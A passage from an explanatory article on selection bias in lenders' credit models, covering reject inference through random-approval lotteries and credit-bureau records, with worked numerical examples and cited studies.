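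The pattern may depend on the set-up. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025), Scarone and Baeza-Yates simulated a bank that started with a random sample of customers, then lent only to people its latest model approved, without reject inference. Accuracy fell slightly over time, while precision and recall improved. In both papers, some of the usual measures improved as selection bias grew, so a lender cannot use them to tell whether its model is getting better.

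*The Illusion of Improvement* proposes "controlled exploration" to break the cycle. In machine learning, exploration means deliberately trying options that the current model rates poorly. A lender would do this by granting some loans it would otherwise refuse.

### Applicants can decline a random approval

Random approval removes selection by the lender, because good and bad applicants in a cell have the same chance of an offer. It does not remove selection by applicants, who still choose whether to accept. In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 applicants with identical files would repay, and a better-informed rival attracts half of the good applicants and a tenth of the bad ones. If the first lender approves 500 of the 1,000 by lottery, it makes offers to about 400 good applicants and 100 bad ones. Of these, about 200 good and 90 bad accept. The lender sees 69% repay, the same as without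 a lottery, although the true rate among all applicants is 80%.

All 1,967 of Monedo's lottery loans have a repayment outcome, so they exclude anyone who won approval and then turned the loan down. The 66% bad rate is right for people who would take a loan from Monedo, which is the rate a lender needs for pricing, but it may be wrong for applicants as a whole. The difference is probably smallest among people Monedo usually refused, since they likely have few other offers.

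Low take-up also slows a lottery. On the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, 14.7% of approved applicants accepted. At that rate, a lender would need about 6,800 random approvals to get 1,000 outcomes. A very attractive lottery offer, as in the extension of Karlan and Zinman's design, would reduce both problems but cost more.

A lottery can still test whether the lender's own decisions leave repayment labels missing at random. The test compares applicants with the same recorded facts, some of whom got loans in the usual way and others by lottery. If the usual process used only recorded facts, the two groups should repay at the same rate. If a loan officer had useful private information, the usual borrowers would repay more often. The applicants' own choices affect both groups, and these effects roughly cancel out if both groups got the same terms.

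Kozodoi and colleagues instead infer that Monedo's labels were probably close to MAR, because software made the decisions and the Heckman models did poorly. The first reason is stronger, since by their own account a Heckman model also does poorly whenever the lender's score is accurate.

### Repayment records from other lenders

Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record whether they repaid. Ash and Meester proposed in 2002 that lenders use these records in place of the missing outcomes. In their test on business leases, this gave an estimated bad rate much closer to the true one than using no reject inference. Chen and Åstebro warn of problems with legality, data quality and cost, and Ehrhardt and colleagues say that French lenders don't have this option.

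A bureau record also exists only if the applicant approached another lender, was approved and accepted the loan, and each of these steps can depend on whether the applicant would repay. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people with identical files, of whom 500 would repay. Another lender can see their bank transactions, and lends to 300 of those who would repay and 100 of those who wouldn't. In the bureau's records, 75% repaid, so the first lender concludes that it turned away a fairly safe group. The true rate for the whole group is 50%. The records overstate it because people who would repay were three times as likely to get a loan, which is a selection ratio of 3.

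The terms of the other loan can distort the records in the opposite direction. Lenders that accept people whom others refuse often charge more, and some borrowers who could have repaid a loan from the first lender will default on the more expensive loan.

A bureau's credit score is a worse substitute than a repayment record because it is a prediction. When Kozodoi and colleagues used bureau scores to label Monedo's refused applicants, the bad rate among the loans the model selected rose from 23.9% to 25.1%.

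A lender can check how far to trust bureau records by running even a small lottery that gives loans to some applicants it would usually refuse. It can then compare these borrowers' repayment rate with the rate in the bureau's records for similar people who borrowed elsewhere. In the example, if everyone who won the lottery took the loan, the lottery rate would be about 50% and the bureau rate 75%. The lender could use this difference to correct the bureau rate for the many refused applicants outside the lottery, as long as other lenders kept choosing borrowers in the same way.
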